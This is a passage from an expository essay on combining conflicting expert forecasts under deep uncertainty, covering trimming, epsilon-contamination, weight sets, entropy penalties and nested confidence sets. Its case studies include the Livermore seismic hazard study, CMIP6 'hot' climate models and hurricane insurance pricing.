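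In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää objects to all averages, trimmed or not, because they always stay between the lowest and highest forecasts. Suppose two doctors start from a 50 percent chance that a patient has a disease. Each runs an independent test and arrives at 70 percent. Someone who knew both results would say 84 percent, but any average of the two forecasts is 70. Averages can also lose information from an outlier. If the tenth expert has seen all the evidence that the other nine have, plus one important finding that they haven't, then 30 percent is the best forecast, the other nine add nothing to it, and trimming would discard it.

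### Why trimming's record may not carry over to catastrophes

Economists find out every few months whether their inflation forecasts were right, so a method that discards useful ones soon scores worse. Catastrophes are rare, so the wrong method for forecasting them can score better for a long time.

Suppose panels like this one forecast many unrelated catastrophes, and the lone dissenter's 30 percent is correct in one case out of ten, while the majority's 1 percent is correct in the other nine. Catastrophes then happen in 3.9 percent of cases, so the plain average is right and the trimmed average is much too low. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for which lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

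After 17 cases, there is a 51 percent chance that no catastrophe has happened, in which case the trimmed average has the better score. The plain average's expected lead doesn't reach twice its standard error until about 700 cases. Meanwhile, someone who follows the trimmed average and never buys the precaution loses 39 per case on average, compared with 30 for someone who always buys it.

Symmetric trimming also tends to lower the average of small probabilities. An inflation forecast can be too high or too low by similar amounts, but a probability forecast of 1 percent can be at most 1 point too high and up to 99 points too low. When most forecasts are close to zero, dropping the highest and the lowest usually removes one forecast far above the rest and one near them. In the ten-expert case, this lowers the average by about three quarters.

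### Contaminating a base prior

Trimming gives the tenth expert no weight, while maxmin lets the expert's forecast determine the value of going without the precaution. Epsilon-contamination allows for positions in between. The analyst starts with a base prior π₀ and supposes that it may be partly wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write each prior in the resulting set as

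π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here q is the contamination, another probability distribution, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible. If L is the loss, its expected value is linear in the probabilities:

E_π[L] = (1 − ε) × E_π₀[L] + ε × E_q[L]

The first term is the same for every q. The worst case for a maxmin chooser is therefore

(1 − ε) × E_π₀[L] + ε × (max over allowed q of E_q[L])

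With the nine experts' 1 percent as the base prior, the expected loss is 10. The analyst sets ε at 5 percent. If any distribution may contaminate the base, the worst one makes the catastrophe certain, so the expected loss rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 and the analyst buys the precaution. If the only permitted contamination is the tenth expert's forecast, the expected loss is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 300 = 24.5, which is too low for the analyst to buy it.

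Setting each worst case equal to the precaution's cost gives the value of ε at which the decision changes:

- Any contamination: 10 + 990ε = 30, so ε = 20/990, or about 2.0 percent.
- Only the tenth expert's: 10 + 290ε = 30, so ε = 20/290, or about 6.9 percent.

The second equation also covers the earlier methods. Trimming sets ε to zero, a weight of 1/100 sets it to 1 percent, the plain average to 10 percent, and maxmin over all ten experts to 100 percent. Whether to exclude the tenth expert depends on whether that expert deserves more than 6.9 percent of the weight.

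When the contaminating distribution can be anything, the answer would still be 59.5 if the tenth expert had never joined the panel. An ε of 5 percent would also justify spending up to 50 on protection against any disaster that would cost 1,000, even one that all ten experts considered impossible. People can imagine an unlimited number of such disasters, so the analyst needs some other way to decide which ones deserve attention.

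Berger and Berliner also consider two narrower classes. One allows only symmetric contaminations with a single peak, and the other allows any contamination that leaves the final prior π with a single peak. These conditions concern the shape of a distribution, so they apply only to a quantity with more than two possible values.

Suppose the catastrophe is a flood that reaches the highest of five equal height bands. The base prior gives the bands, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 1, 2, 94, 2 and 1 percent, spread evenly within each band. The same precaution costs 30 and prevents a loss of 1,000.

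| Contaminations allowed | Worst expected loss at ε = 5% | ε at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 59.5 | 2.0% |
| Any that leaves π with one peak | 39.3 | 3.1% |
| Symmetric around the middle band, with one peak | 19.5 | 10.5% |

If π must have one peak, the analyst has to put some of the contamination in the second-highest band, because putting it all in the highest band would make that band the more likely of the two. A symmetric contamination with one peak can put at most a fifth of its probability in the highest band.

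Symmetry is hard to justify here, since the main worry is that floods will be higher than expected. The single-peak condition is more natural when experts share a theory and are unsure of the details than when camps disagree about how the world works. If one camp expects ordinary floods and another expects a collapsing ice sheet to cause much higher ones, a fair combination of their views may well have two peaks.

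Moreno, Martinez and Cano discuss classes in which the contamination must preserve some of the base prior's probabilities. If the analyst trusts the combined probability of 3 percent for the two highest bands, the contamination can only move that 3 percent between them, and the worst expected loss at an ε of 5 percent is just 11. Fixing this one probability can therefore settle the decision, so the analyst needs good evidence for it.

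### What could justify a value of epsilon

One possible source for ε is the record of similar forecasts. If 10 out of 200 comparable expert consensuses turned out to be badly wrong, an ε of 5 percent has some support. But the analyst needs to know how they were wrong. Some may have been too pessimistic, and where others understated the danger, the true chance of catastrophe may have been 10 or 30 percent. Allowing any contaminating distribution treats every such failure as if it made the catastrophe certain.

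The value of epsilon can also come from the share of qualified people who reject the base prior, as Budnitz and colleagues proposed. This share is easier to measure, but it has the same weakness as any head count.

Some people may also choose a larger ε because they are more cautious. That is a legitimate reason, but the analyst should then present ε as a preference. Otherwise a reader could mistake it for an estimate of how often experts are wrong and count it as evidence.

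The analyst may not need an exact value of ε. In the ten-expert example, the precaution isn't worth buying under either class of contamination if ε is below 2.0 percent, and it is worth buying under both if ε is above 6.9 percent. Between those figures, the answer depends on whether the analyst guards against every possible contamination or only the tenth expert's forecast.

### The fifth ground-motion expert at Livermore

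In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored the other. The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

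A common explanation is that one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts drove up the mean. These experts estimated how strongly the ground would shake at various distances from an earthquake. Budnitz and colleagues point out that hazard estimates can differ by several powers of ten, so under equal weights one indefensibly high probability can swamp everyone else's, "as it has in some studies". Even the outlying expert may not think the resulting average represents the community. They call the treatment of outliers a primary motivation for their procedure.

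The US Department of Energy (DOE) wrote *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) to help its own sites use the two studies. The guidelines report Livermore's finding that the results were extremely sensitive to the fifth expert's input, especially at sites on rock. Risk Engineering, a consulting firm, recommended deleting that expert. It found the expert's model generally inconsistent with shaking recorded in the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec, although no single model fitted those records at every distance. The expert had also combined a relationship measured in California with one from eastern North America, where the ground may respond differently.

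The fifth expert wasn't the only cause. Livermore used separate experts to estimate how often earthquakes happen, and Risk Engineering considered the ranges from four of them unrealistically wide. The most extreme, DOE notes, was a range for the source zone near Charleston, South Carolina, that included an earthquake above magnitude 5 every 20 days. Even without the fifth ground-motion expert, the two studies' results differed. DOE divided the 85th-percentile estimate of the hazard by the median. For the kinds of shaking where this comparison was most consistent, the ratio was 3.0 to 4.5 in the EPRI study and 7 to 9 in Livermore's without the fifth expert.

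Another consulting firm, Jack Benjamin and Associates, examined Livermore's results for DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which included 2,750 hazard curves calculated from different combinations of assumptions. DOE reports that the highest 21 curves contributed about half of the mean, and the highest one alone contributed 13 percent. That curve gave a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking above a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If it were right, the chance of a century without such shaking would be less than one in a million. Historical records can therefore provide strong evidence against this curve, but they provide little evidence about a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year.

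An extreme curve may also be one that nobody believes, because each curve combines a view of how often earthquakes happen with a view of how shaking spreads, and the two views usually come from different people. Livermore acknowledged that some combinations of assumptions produced true outliers. Checking each expert separately can miss these outliers, so the analyst should also check the combinations that contribute most to the result.

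While writing its guidelines, DOE left the fifth expert out of one draft, put the expert back in a later draft, and left the expert out again in the final version. A reviewer quoted by DOE said that including the expert raised the peak acceleration in the guidelines by about 25 to 40 percent. In the final version, DOE recommended using the median curves from both studies, which is the most extreme form of trimming. It also concluded that neither study's mean curve should be used as a site's single hazard curve, because it doubted that the highest curves were realistic. Risk Engineering also recommended leaving one EPRI team's input out at Savannah River because the team hadn't fully accounted for past earthquakes nearby.

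Livermore, meanwhile, questioned its experts again to improve their estimates of uncertainty. Sobel (1993) presents the results in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for 69 Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. The fifth expert changed the disputed model, and the other experts revised or clarified their estimates. In preliminary results for Savannah River, the mean hazard fell by a factor of about eight at one level of shaking.

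Livermore's researchers concluded that the gap between the two studies came from how each had questioned its experts. According to a National Research Council panel, correcting for this reduced the gap from orders of magnitude to small factors. If Livermore had simply deleted the fifth expert, it would have kept the other experts' badly specified ranges. Going back to the experts is also risky, because someone who learns that they are the outlier may give in to pressure. The analyst should therefore record the original answer and the reason for any change.

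### Climate models that run hot

CMIP6 has a different kind of outlier: a large group of models that are unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide. About 18 percent of CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27 percent are more sensitive than any model in CMIP5. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) lists two proposed causes: stronger warming feedbacks from clouds, and changes in how the models represent aerosols, the small particles that mostly cool the climate.

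The IPCC compared the models with past temperatures, evidence about ancient climates, and studies of physical processes. It gave climate sensitivity a 66 percent chance of lying between 2.5 and 4°C, which it calls the "likely" range. Its projections of global temperature, which combine the models with this other evidence, are 0.2 to 0.7°C lower in 2100 than the plain average of the CMIP6 models, depending on the emissions scenario.

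The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and several colleagues argued in a 2022 *Nature* comment that other researchers should follow the IPCC's example. They explain the proposal in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). The IPCC published adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local droughts or crop yields still had to use the models directly, and many gave every model equal weight. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* describes one study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after 18°C of warming by 2300, an outcome the article calls extremely unlikely.

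Hausfather and colleagues suggest keeping only models whose transient climate response is between 1.4 and 2.2°C. Transient climate response is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year. This test removes about 40 percent of the models, including some that warm too little, and the remaining models closely reproduce the IPCC's global temperatures. A test based on climate sensitivity would remove about 60 percent.

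If the date doesn't matter, they recommend keeping every model and comparing them at the same amount of warming, such as 2°C. A hot model may reach 2°C too early but still simulate rainfall in a 2°C world well. For example, projected drought in southwestern North America is largely unrelated to a model's climate sensitivity. Policymakers still need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2°C.

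Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) opposed the proposal in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Deep South Challenge also defends the hot simulations as a way to study what would happen if climate sensitivity were very high. Skeptical Science's *Doubling down?* reports another objection, that scientists had used these models in IPCC reports and that screening them by sensitivity now creates an unjustified bias against high values.

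Much of the evidence for the accepted range comes from measured temperatures and ancient climates rather than from the other models, which weakens the charge of bias. It is less clear how well that evidence predicts the future. In recent decades, parts of the tropical Pacific have warmed less than most models simulate, which has probably increased cloud cover and slowed global warming. If this pattern changes, a model that looks too hot today could turn out to be closer to the truth. In 2025, climate scientists were still arguing about such patterns, and some thought the patterns made existing estimates of sensitivity more likely to be too high than too low.

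Much of the dispute is about how much weight to give the hot models, and Hausfather and colleagues don't want to discard them altogether. They put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5 percent and recommend the hot models for studying such unlikely but dangerous outcomes. Equal weights would overrepresent these models, which make up 18 percent of the collection. Part of the excess may come from duplication, since the models are not truly independent.

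Screening by the likely range is risky for a maxmin chooser, who ignores weights. The range leaves out about a third of the probability, and if half of that is on the hot side, the chooser ignores hot outcomes with about a one in six chance of happening. With epsilon-contamination, the chooser could instead use the screened models as the base prior and the hot models as the permitted contamination. Measurements and evidence from ancient climates would then support an ε slightly above 5 percent. Analysts usually have weaker evidence for choosing ε.

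## Combining the admitted opinions, with full or partial membership

Suppose the farmer has settled on two experts, D and E, and neither will commit to a single forecast. D puts the chance of a dry season at 10 to 30 percent, and E puts it at 20 to 45 percent. Each range is a set of priors, and the farmer has to combine them into a single set.

The union keeps every probability that at least one expert considers possible. The intersection keeps only those that both consider possible. The farmer can also average a prior from D's range with one from E's, using either fixed weights or weights that vary within limits. Maxmin then gives:

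| Rule | Chance of a dry season | Maize | Sorghum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 20–30% | 70 | 62 | Maize |
| Average with equal weights | 15–37.5% | 62.5 | 61.5 | Maize |
| Average with D's weight anywhere from 25 to 75% | 12.5–41.25% | 58.8 | 61.3 | Sorghum |
| Union | 10–45% | 55 | 61 | Sorghum |

Two farmers can therefore agree on which experts to admit and still plant different crops. Adding experts can widen the union and narrow the intersection, but never the reverse.

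### When the experts' ranges don't overlap

Suppose E now says 35 to 45 percent. No probability lies in both D's and E's ranges, so the intersection is empty. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, explains the problem in terms of bets. A ticket that pays 100 if the season is dry is worth at least 35 by E's range and at most 30 by D's. A farmer who trusts both completely would buy the ticket for 34 and sell it for 31, losing 3 whatever the weather.

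Troffaes objects that using the intersection when there is one, and the union otherwise, makes the result unstable. If E's range is 30 to 45 percent, the intersection is exactly 30 percent and the farmer plants maize, by 70 to 63. If E's range is 31 to 45 percent, the farmer has to use the union, 10 to 45 percent, and plants sorghum.

The intersection can mislead even when it exists, because it becomes more precise as the experts come closer to contradicting each other. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives an example with two states. One expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another thinks the reverse. Their opinions overlap only at 50–50, so the decision maker gets a precise probability even though both experts are unsure.

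Basili (2018), in *Aggregation of experts' opinions and conditional consensus opinion*, asks conflicting experts to revise their probability ranges until they overlap. To test for overlap, the analyst takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound any expert gives for each outcome. The ranges overlap if none of these lower bounds exceeds its upper bound, the lower bounds add up to at most 1, and the upper bounds add up to at least 1. Basili then uses a central point of the overlap, called the Steiner point, as the consensus probability.

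With two outcomes, the Steiner point is the midpoint, which is 25 percent for the farmer's original ranges. Basili's worked example has three outcomes, with lower bounds of 2/14, 3/14 and 4/14 and upper bounds of 6/14, 5/14 and 7/14. His formula gives probabilities of about 30, 30 and 40 percent. (The paper prints 27, 37 and 36 percent because its intermediate values don't match the formula.)

Going back to the experts worked well at Livermore, where it uncovered badly specified ranges. But Basili's method requires them to revise until they agree, whether or not they have learned anything, and it has no procedure for a camp that refuses. It also produces a single probability, which removes the ambiguity the experts' ranges expressed.

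Troffaes keeps the conflict and asks how far the analyst trusts each expert. When every pair of experts conflicts, the value of an option is

V(f) = t₁ × V₁(f) + … + t_n × V_n(f) + (1 − t₁ − … − t_n) × (worst outcome of f)

Here V_i(f) is the lowest expected utility of f within expert i's range, and t_i is the least trust the analyst places in that expert. Under total conflict, these trust levels can't add up to more than 1. Suppose the farmer gives D and E trust levels of 40 percent each. Maize is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 55 + 0.2 × 0 = 50, and sorghum is worth 0.4 × 61 + 0.4 × 63.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 61.8.

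Maize does worse here than under the union, where it scores 55. This is because the 20 percent of trust the farmer withheld goes to a distribution in which drought is certain, even though neither expert considers drought certain. This method is epsilon-contamination, where the base is an average of the experts and the contamination can be any distribution.

When some experts agree, Troffaes spreads the weight over groups of compatible experts and uses the intersection of each group's opinions. If the analyst fully trusts every expert, the result is the ordinary intersection of all their opinions, provided it exists. The trust levels are hard to set because each is how likely a hypothetical representative expert is to accept everything the real expert says. Troffaes also offers a more practical interpretation, in which the trust level is how often the analyst is willing to act on that expert's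 advice.

### Sets of weights

Crès and colleagues recommend averaging the experts with weights that can vary. If expert i has the set of priors P_i, the decision maker's set is

P = {sum over i of w_i × p_i, for every w in W and every p_i in P_i}

W is a set of lists, each dividing a total weight of 1 among the experts. If W contains a single list, the decision maker uses fixed weights. If it contains every possible list, the result is the union together with its mixtures.

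Crès and colleagues think the full union may be too cautious because it ignores how many experts hold a view. If nine experts put the chance of an event at 40 percent and one puts it at 10, the union runs from 10 to 40 percent. The range is the same if nine experts say 10 percent and one says 40. But if the lone expert's weight is limited to between 5 and 30 percent, the range is 31 to 38.5 percent in the first case and 11.5 to 19 percent in the second.

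The decision maker doesn't need to see the experts' full ranges. Crès and colleagues prove that maxmin over P gives the same value as

V(f) = min over w in W of (sum over i of w_i × V_i(f))

D values maize at 70 and E values it at 55. If D's weight can be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, the lowest average is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 55 = 58.75, which matches the table.

Their main theorem shows when a decision maker must combine opinions in this way. It assumes that the experts and the decision maker all use maxmin and all have the same utility function. The condition is that if every expert values an option f at least as highly as a weighted average of their own values for some other options, the decision maker must do so too. In symbols, if

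V_i(f) ≥ sum over k of a_k × V_i(f_k) for every expert i

then the same inequality must hold for the decision maker's V. Crès and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when some closed, convex W produces the decision maker's priors by the formula above.

Under plain unanimity, the decision maker prefers f to g whenever every expert does. This covers only the case with one other option, and it isn't enough because the 50–50 intersection satisfies it but fails the stronger condition. Suppose one bet pays 100 in state 1 and another pays 100 in state 2. One expert values them at 50 and 0, and the other at 0 and 50, so both consider a sure 25 as good as the average value of the two bets. The decision maker values each bet at 50, so the average is 50 rather than 25.

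The proof works roughly as follows:

1. If every expert gives two options the same value, unanimity makes the decision maker value them equally too. The decision maker's value is therefore a function φ of the experts' values, and it never falls when theirs rise.
2. Under maxmin, doubling every payoff doubles an option's value, and adding 10 to every payoff adds 10 to it. This is true for the experts and the decision maker, so φ scales and shifts in the same way.
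3. The stronger condition makes φ concave, so its value at an average of several lists of expert values is at least the average of its values at those lists.
4. At any point, a concave function has a flat surface that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Because φ never falls, the surface's coefficients can't be negative. Because φ shifts with the payoffs, they add up to 1, and because it scales, there is no constant term. Each surface is therefore a weighted average of the experts' values, φ is the lowest of these averages, and W is built from their weights.

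The last step repeats Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument for maxmin, with the question of which expert is right taking the place of the weather.

Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, gets the same formula from plain unanimity by asking for a rule that works whatever the experts say. Hill also requires that the decision maker's value for an option depend only on the experts' values for that option. With at least three states, only rules with a fixed set of weights qualify, and each rule's set is unique. With two states, other rules also qualify, such as averaging the highest and lowest expert values.

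In Hill's result, W stays the same whatever the experts say. A decision maker who accepts his conditions therefore can't do what trimming does, which is to reduce an expert's weight for turning out to be an outlier. Any reduction has to be based on something known beforehand, such as a poor record on calibration questions. This guards well against finding fault with an expert only after seeing the forecast, but it also prevents the decision maker from correcting an obvious mistake.

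Under this approach, excluding a camp means giving it zero weight in every list in W. A camp with any positive weight can affect the decision. Maxmin gives the camp the upper limit of its weight in W if it is more pessimistic about an option than the others, and the lower limit if it is more optimistic. In the ten-expert catastrophe example, the precaution is therefore worth buying if the tenth expert's upper limit is above 6.9 percent, whatever the lower limit is.

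The theorem doesn't determine these limits. One way to set them is to cap how far the weights can be from equal, as Athanassoglou and Bosetti do. Crès and colleagues say that W can reflect both what the decision maker knows about the experts and how much the decision maker dislikes uncertainty. A wide range of weights may therefore reflect caution rather than doubt about any particular expert.

### Penalties for leaving the list

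Maxmin gives every prior in the set full influence and every other prior none. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) replaced this sharp boundary with a penalty. In their rule, which economists call variational preferences, the minimum covers every possible distribution:

V(f) = min over all p of (E_p[u(f)] + c(p))

The penalty c(p) is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. A distribution with a penalty of 10 lowers an option's score only if the option's expected value under that distribution is more than 10 below the score it would otherwise get. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set of priors and infinite outside it.

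The penalty can also apply to the weights on experts, and Hill extends his theorem to this case. A camp's weight then needs no fixed upper limit, because a large weight can carry a high penalty instead. But someone has to choose a penalty for every possible distribution or list of weights.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make this manageable by basing the penalty on distance from a list of models. Every model on the list, which they call Q, may be wrong. The criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues is

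V(f) = min over all p of (E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q))

A distribution on the list has no penalty. Any other distribution is penalized according to its distance from the nearest listed model. The most convenient distance is relative entropy, multiplied by a constant λ:

c(p, q) = λ × (sum over states s of p(s) × ln[p(s)/q(s)])

A large λ means that the decision maker trusts the list, because even a small departure from it is expensive. With this distance, the criterion simplifies to

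V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ × ln(sum over s of q(s) × e^(−u(f(s))/λ))

Suppose the farmer lists only experts A and B, who put the chance of a dry season at 10 and 20 percent, and leaves out C, who puts it at 50 percent. At λ = 100, the distribution that determines maize's score has a 40 percent chance of a dry season. Maize's expected utility under it is 59.5, and its distance from B's forecast adds a penalty of 10.9, so maize scores 70.5 after rounding. Under C's forecast, maize has an expected utility of only 50, but the penalty is 22.3, for a total of 72.3. C's forecast is therefore still considered, but a smaller departure from B's forecast gives maize a lower score.

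| λ | Maize | Sorghum | Chance of drought that determines maize's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 97% |
| 50 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 65% |
| 100 | 70.5 | 61.0 | 40% |
| 200 | 75.6 | 61.0 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 79.2 | 61.0 | 22% |
| No limit | 80 | 61 | 20% |

As λ grows, the rule becomes maxmin over the listed models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a maxmin chooser as someone who dislikes not knowing which model is right but doesn't fear that they are all wrong. Such a person always chooses an option that is best under every listed model, if there is one. But when λ is below about 55, the farmer plants sorghum even though maize is better under both A and B.

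Whether that much caution is reasonable depends on the evidence behind the list. At λ = 55, the distribution that determines maize's score gives drought a probability of about 61 percent. With ten seasons of records, the detection-error probability between this distribution and B's forecast is about 9 percent, so the records would probably have revealed such a large error. A farmer who uses a cut-off of 10 percent should choose a higher λ and plant maize.

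Another approach is to infer λ from a person's choices. Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* links λ to observable behavior for the version of the rule with one reference model. The inferred value measures the person's caution, not how wrong the models are likely to be. λ also depends on the units of utility. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on the ranking of options as halving λ, so a value that suits one field may be far too cautious for a whole farm.

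The choice of distance can also change the decision. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider the Gini index, under which a model's score for an option is usually its expected utility minus the variance of utility divided by 2λ. At λ = 50, maize then scores 80 − 1,600/100 = 64, and the farmer plants maize instead of sorghum. The two distances are almost the same for small departures from a model, but relative entropy penalizes large ones less in this example.

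### Events that every listed model rules out

Relative entropy divides by q(s), so the penalty is infinite if p assigns positive probability to an event that has zero probability under every listed model. If A and B both assign zero probability to a new disease that destroys maize, the disease has no effect on the farmer's choice, however small λ is. The Gini index has the same limitation. This limitation follows from one of the criterion's axioms, which requires indifference between two options if they give the same outcome with probability one under every listed model.

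A model that gives the event even a tiny probability can have a large effect. In the earlier example, the catastrophe would cost 1,000 and the precaution costs 30. With λ at 100, the precaution is worth nothing if every listed model puts the chance of the catastrophe at zero. If one model puts it at 1 in 63,000, the precaution is worth buying, although the expected loss under that model is less than 0.02. Someone who uses this rule to avoid arguing about membership will still have to argue about any model that gives a small probability to an event the other models rule out.

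Epsilon-contamination that allows any distribution doesn't have this gap, but it guards against every imaginable disaster. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that a decision maker who allows for too many kinds of error may be left with little useful to say.

### Larger sets for higher stakes

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) lets the set of priors grow with the importance of the decision. In his example, a governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the chance of the fumes reaching the fields is at most 1 in 100,000 and approves the factory. Then the developers propose growing genetically modified maize instead. The chance of its pollen reaching the fields is the same, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times greater.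 The governor no longer feels sure enough of the estimate and refuses.

Hill turns this into a bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of a million. The governor knows that at least 990,000 balls are blue and at least one is red, and advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. A large bet pays $10 million if the ball is blue and loses $1 billion if it is red. If the governor ignores the advisers and allows for 10,000 red balls, this bet is worth 0.99 × $10 million − 0.01 × $1 billion, or −$100,000. A small bet has the same payoffs divided by 1,000. If the governor trusts the advisers for the small bet and allows for only ten red balls, it is worth $9,989.90.

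Refusing the large bet and accepting the small one seems reasonable, but ordinary maxmin doesn't allow it. With a fixed set of priors, dividing every payoff by 1,000 also divides the value by 1,000, so the small bet would be worth −$100. Hill's rule uses a series of nested sets, each containing the one before it:

V(f) = min over p in D(stakes of f) of E_p[u(f)]

D assigns one of the nested sets to each level of stakes, and higher stakes never lead to a smaller set. In the version that Hill studies in detail, an option's stakes depend on its worst possible outcome. The farmer might therefore use a larger set to judge maize, which can be worth nothing, than to judge sorghum, which is always worth at least 60.

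Hill's rule needs only the order in which priors enter the set, not a numerical weight or penalty for each. When the priors come from data, confidence intervals can supply that order. In Hill's illustration, the chance that a reactor part will fail is between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at 95 percent confidence, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at 99 percent. An engineer might use the narrower range for a smelting plant and the wider one for a nuclear plant. Hill later argued, in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), that this approach also guides rational choice better than the main alternatives to a single prior.

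### Pricing hurricane insurance

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies nested sets to hurricane insurance. Risk Management Solutions, a company that sells catastrophe models to insurers, uses 13 models to predict how many hurricanes will reach the US coast. Some of these models are incompatible. One group treats the quiet 1970s and 1980s as part of a natural cycle, so similar conditions could return, while another attributes them mainly to cooling from volcanic particles and so predicts more hurricanes.

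The company gives insurers a weighted average. Roussos and colleagues object that the weights depend on how well the models reproduce past storms, and there are at most 120 years of usable records, while British regulators want insurers to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. Some insurers distrust the average enough to multiply it by a safety factor, but they have no principled way to choose one.

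Roussos and colleagues illustrate the alternative with ten invented models that estimate the chance of a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale in a given year. An insurer wants to sell one policy that pays $100,000 if one does. Holding the necessary capital costs $5,000 a year, so the lowest acceptable premium is $5,000 plus the expected payout. The weighted average of the models' estimates is 0.72 percent, which gives a premium of $5,720. Doubling the probability for safety raises the premium to $6,440.

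The nested sets start with the model that best reproduces past storms and add the others in order of their scores. The insurer then groups the sets into three levels of confidence and uses the smallest set in each. The premiums below for low and high confidence come from the same formula.

| Confidence required | Models in the set | Chance of a strike | Lowest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.70% | $5,700 |
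| Medium | 5 | 0.68–0.76% | $5,760 |
| High | 9 | 0.61–0.91% | $5,910 |

The insurer could go bankrupt, but no lives depend on the decision, so Roussos and colleagues rate the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their insurer requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9, so the premium is $5,760. That is slightly above the price based on the average and well below the price with the safety factor.

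They also show how to treat a doubtful model without excluding it. At first, high confidence required only eight models. The modelers had built the eighth for a different region and didn't want a decision to depend on it, so the insurer raised the requirement to nine. This increased the high-confidence premium from $5,860 to $5,910, because the ninth model gives a higher probability. Doubts about a high-probability model therefore raised the premium, whereas trimming that model or giving it less weight would usually have lowered it.

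The boundaries between levels are the weakest part of the example. If medium confidence required seven models instead of five, the premium would be $5,830. Raising the stakes from just below 0.9 to just above it also adds $150 to the premium. The insurer can defend these boundaries more easily if it uses the same ones for many policies instead of adjusting them for each.

The order of the models may also be hard to justify. Roussos and colleagues doubt that scores give a reliable order for the real hurricane models. If the insurer can still identify a best model, they suggest adding the others by how close their predictions are to it. But they admit that this distance may have nothing to do with a model's quality. An unusual model that happens to be right would be added late and affect only the decisions with the highest stakes. In the worst case, when no method gives a sensible order, even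 the full range of the models deserves only low confidence, and an important decision needs a wider range than the models provide.

### The new numbers

Bradley (2025), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that most theories of ambiguity give insurers only part of what they need, because they take the size of the set as given when someone has to determine it. Partial membership helps with this, but each version replaces a yes-or-no decision with other choices:

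| Rule | How it treats a doubtful camp | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | Limits its weight | Upper and lower limits for each camp |
| Penalty for distance | Counts its forecast at a penalty | λ and a measure of distance |
| Nested sets | Uses its forecast only when the stakes are high | The order of entry, the levels and the stakes for each level |

A set of weights works best when the experts are known and the dispute is about how far to trust each camp, because everyone can see and challenge the limits. The penalty is better suited to a list of similar models that may share an error, but it is a poor substitute for admitting a camp that expects something the others consider impossible. Nested sets make most sense for an organization that uses the same list for many decisions with different stakes. A single decision about a catastrophe already has the highest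 stakes, so the rule uses the largest set and the decision again depends on which camps are in it.

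## Who chooses the models in seismic hazard and climate assessment

Earthquake and climate scientists choose models for official assessments in very different ways. In US seismic hazard studies, a small team examines the serious models and must give written reasons for leaving one out. Climate assessments mostly start from whatever models research groups submit.

The seismic procedure dates from the dispute between Livermore and EPRI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly paid for the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to review the two studies and recommend a better procedure. The committee, Budnitz and colleagues, mainly concluded that studies reached different results because of their procedures, not technical differences, so much of its advice is about who should do what. US regulators adopted the procedure, and analysts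 have since used it in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

A SSHAC study produces a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a disputed question, and each branch is one answer with a weight. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) point out in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* that experts disagree even about simple questions, such as how strongly the ground will typically shake 10 kilometers from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake. Every path through the tree gives its own estimate of the hazard, so the tree is a set of priors with second-order weights.

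### Who does what in a seismic study

The sponsor, often the owner of a nuclear plant, pays for the study, owns the results, and chooses one of four levels of effort, preferably after consulting the regulator. At Level 1, a single analyst can work from published sources. Level 2 adds conversations with people who hold rival views, and Level 3 adds formal workshops. Level 4 replaces the single assessing team with several evaluators or teams working in parallel.

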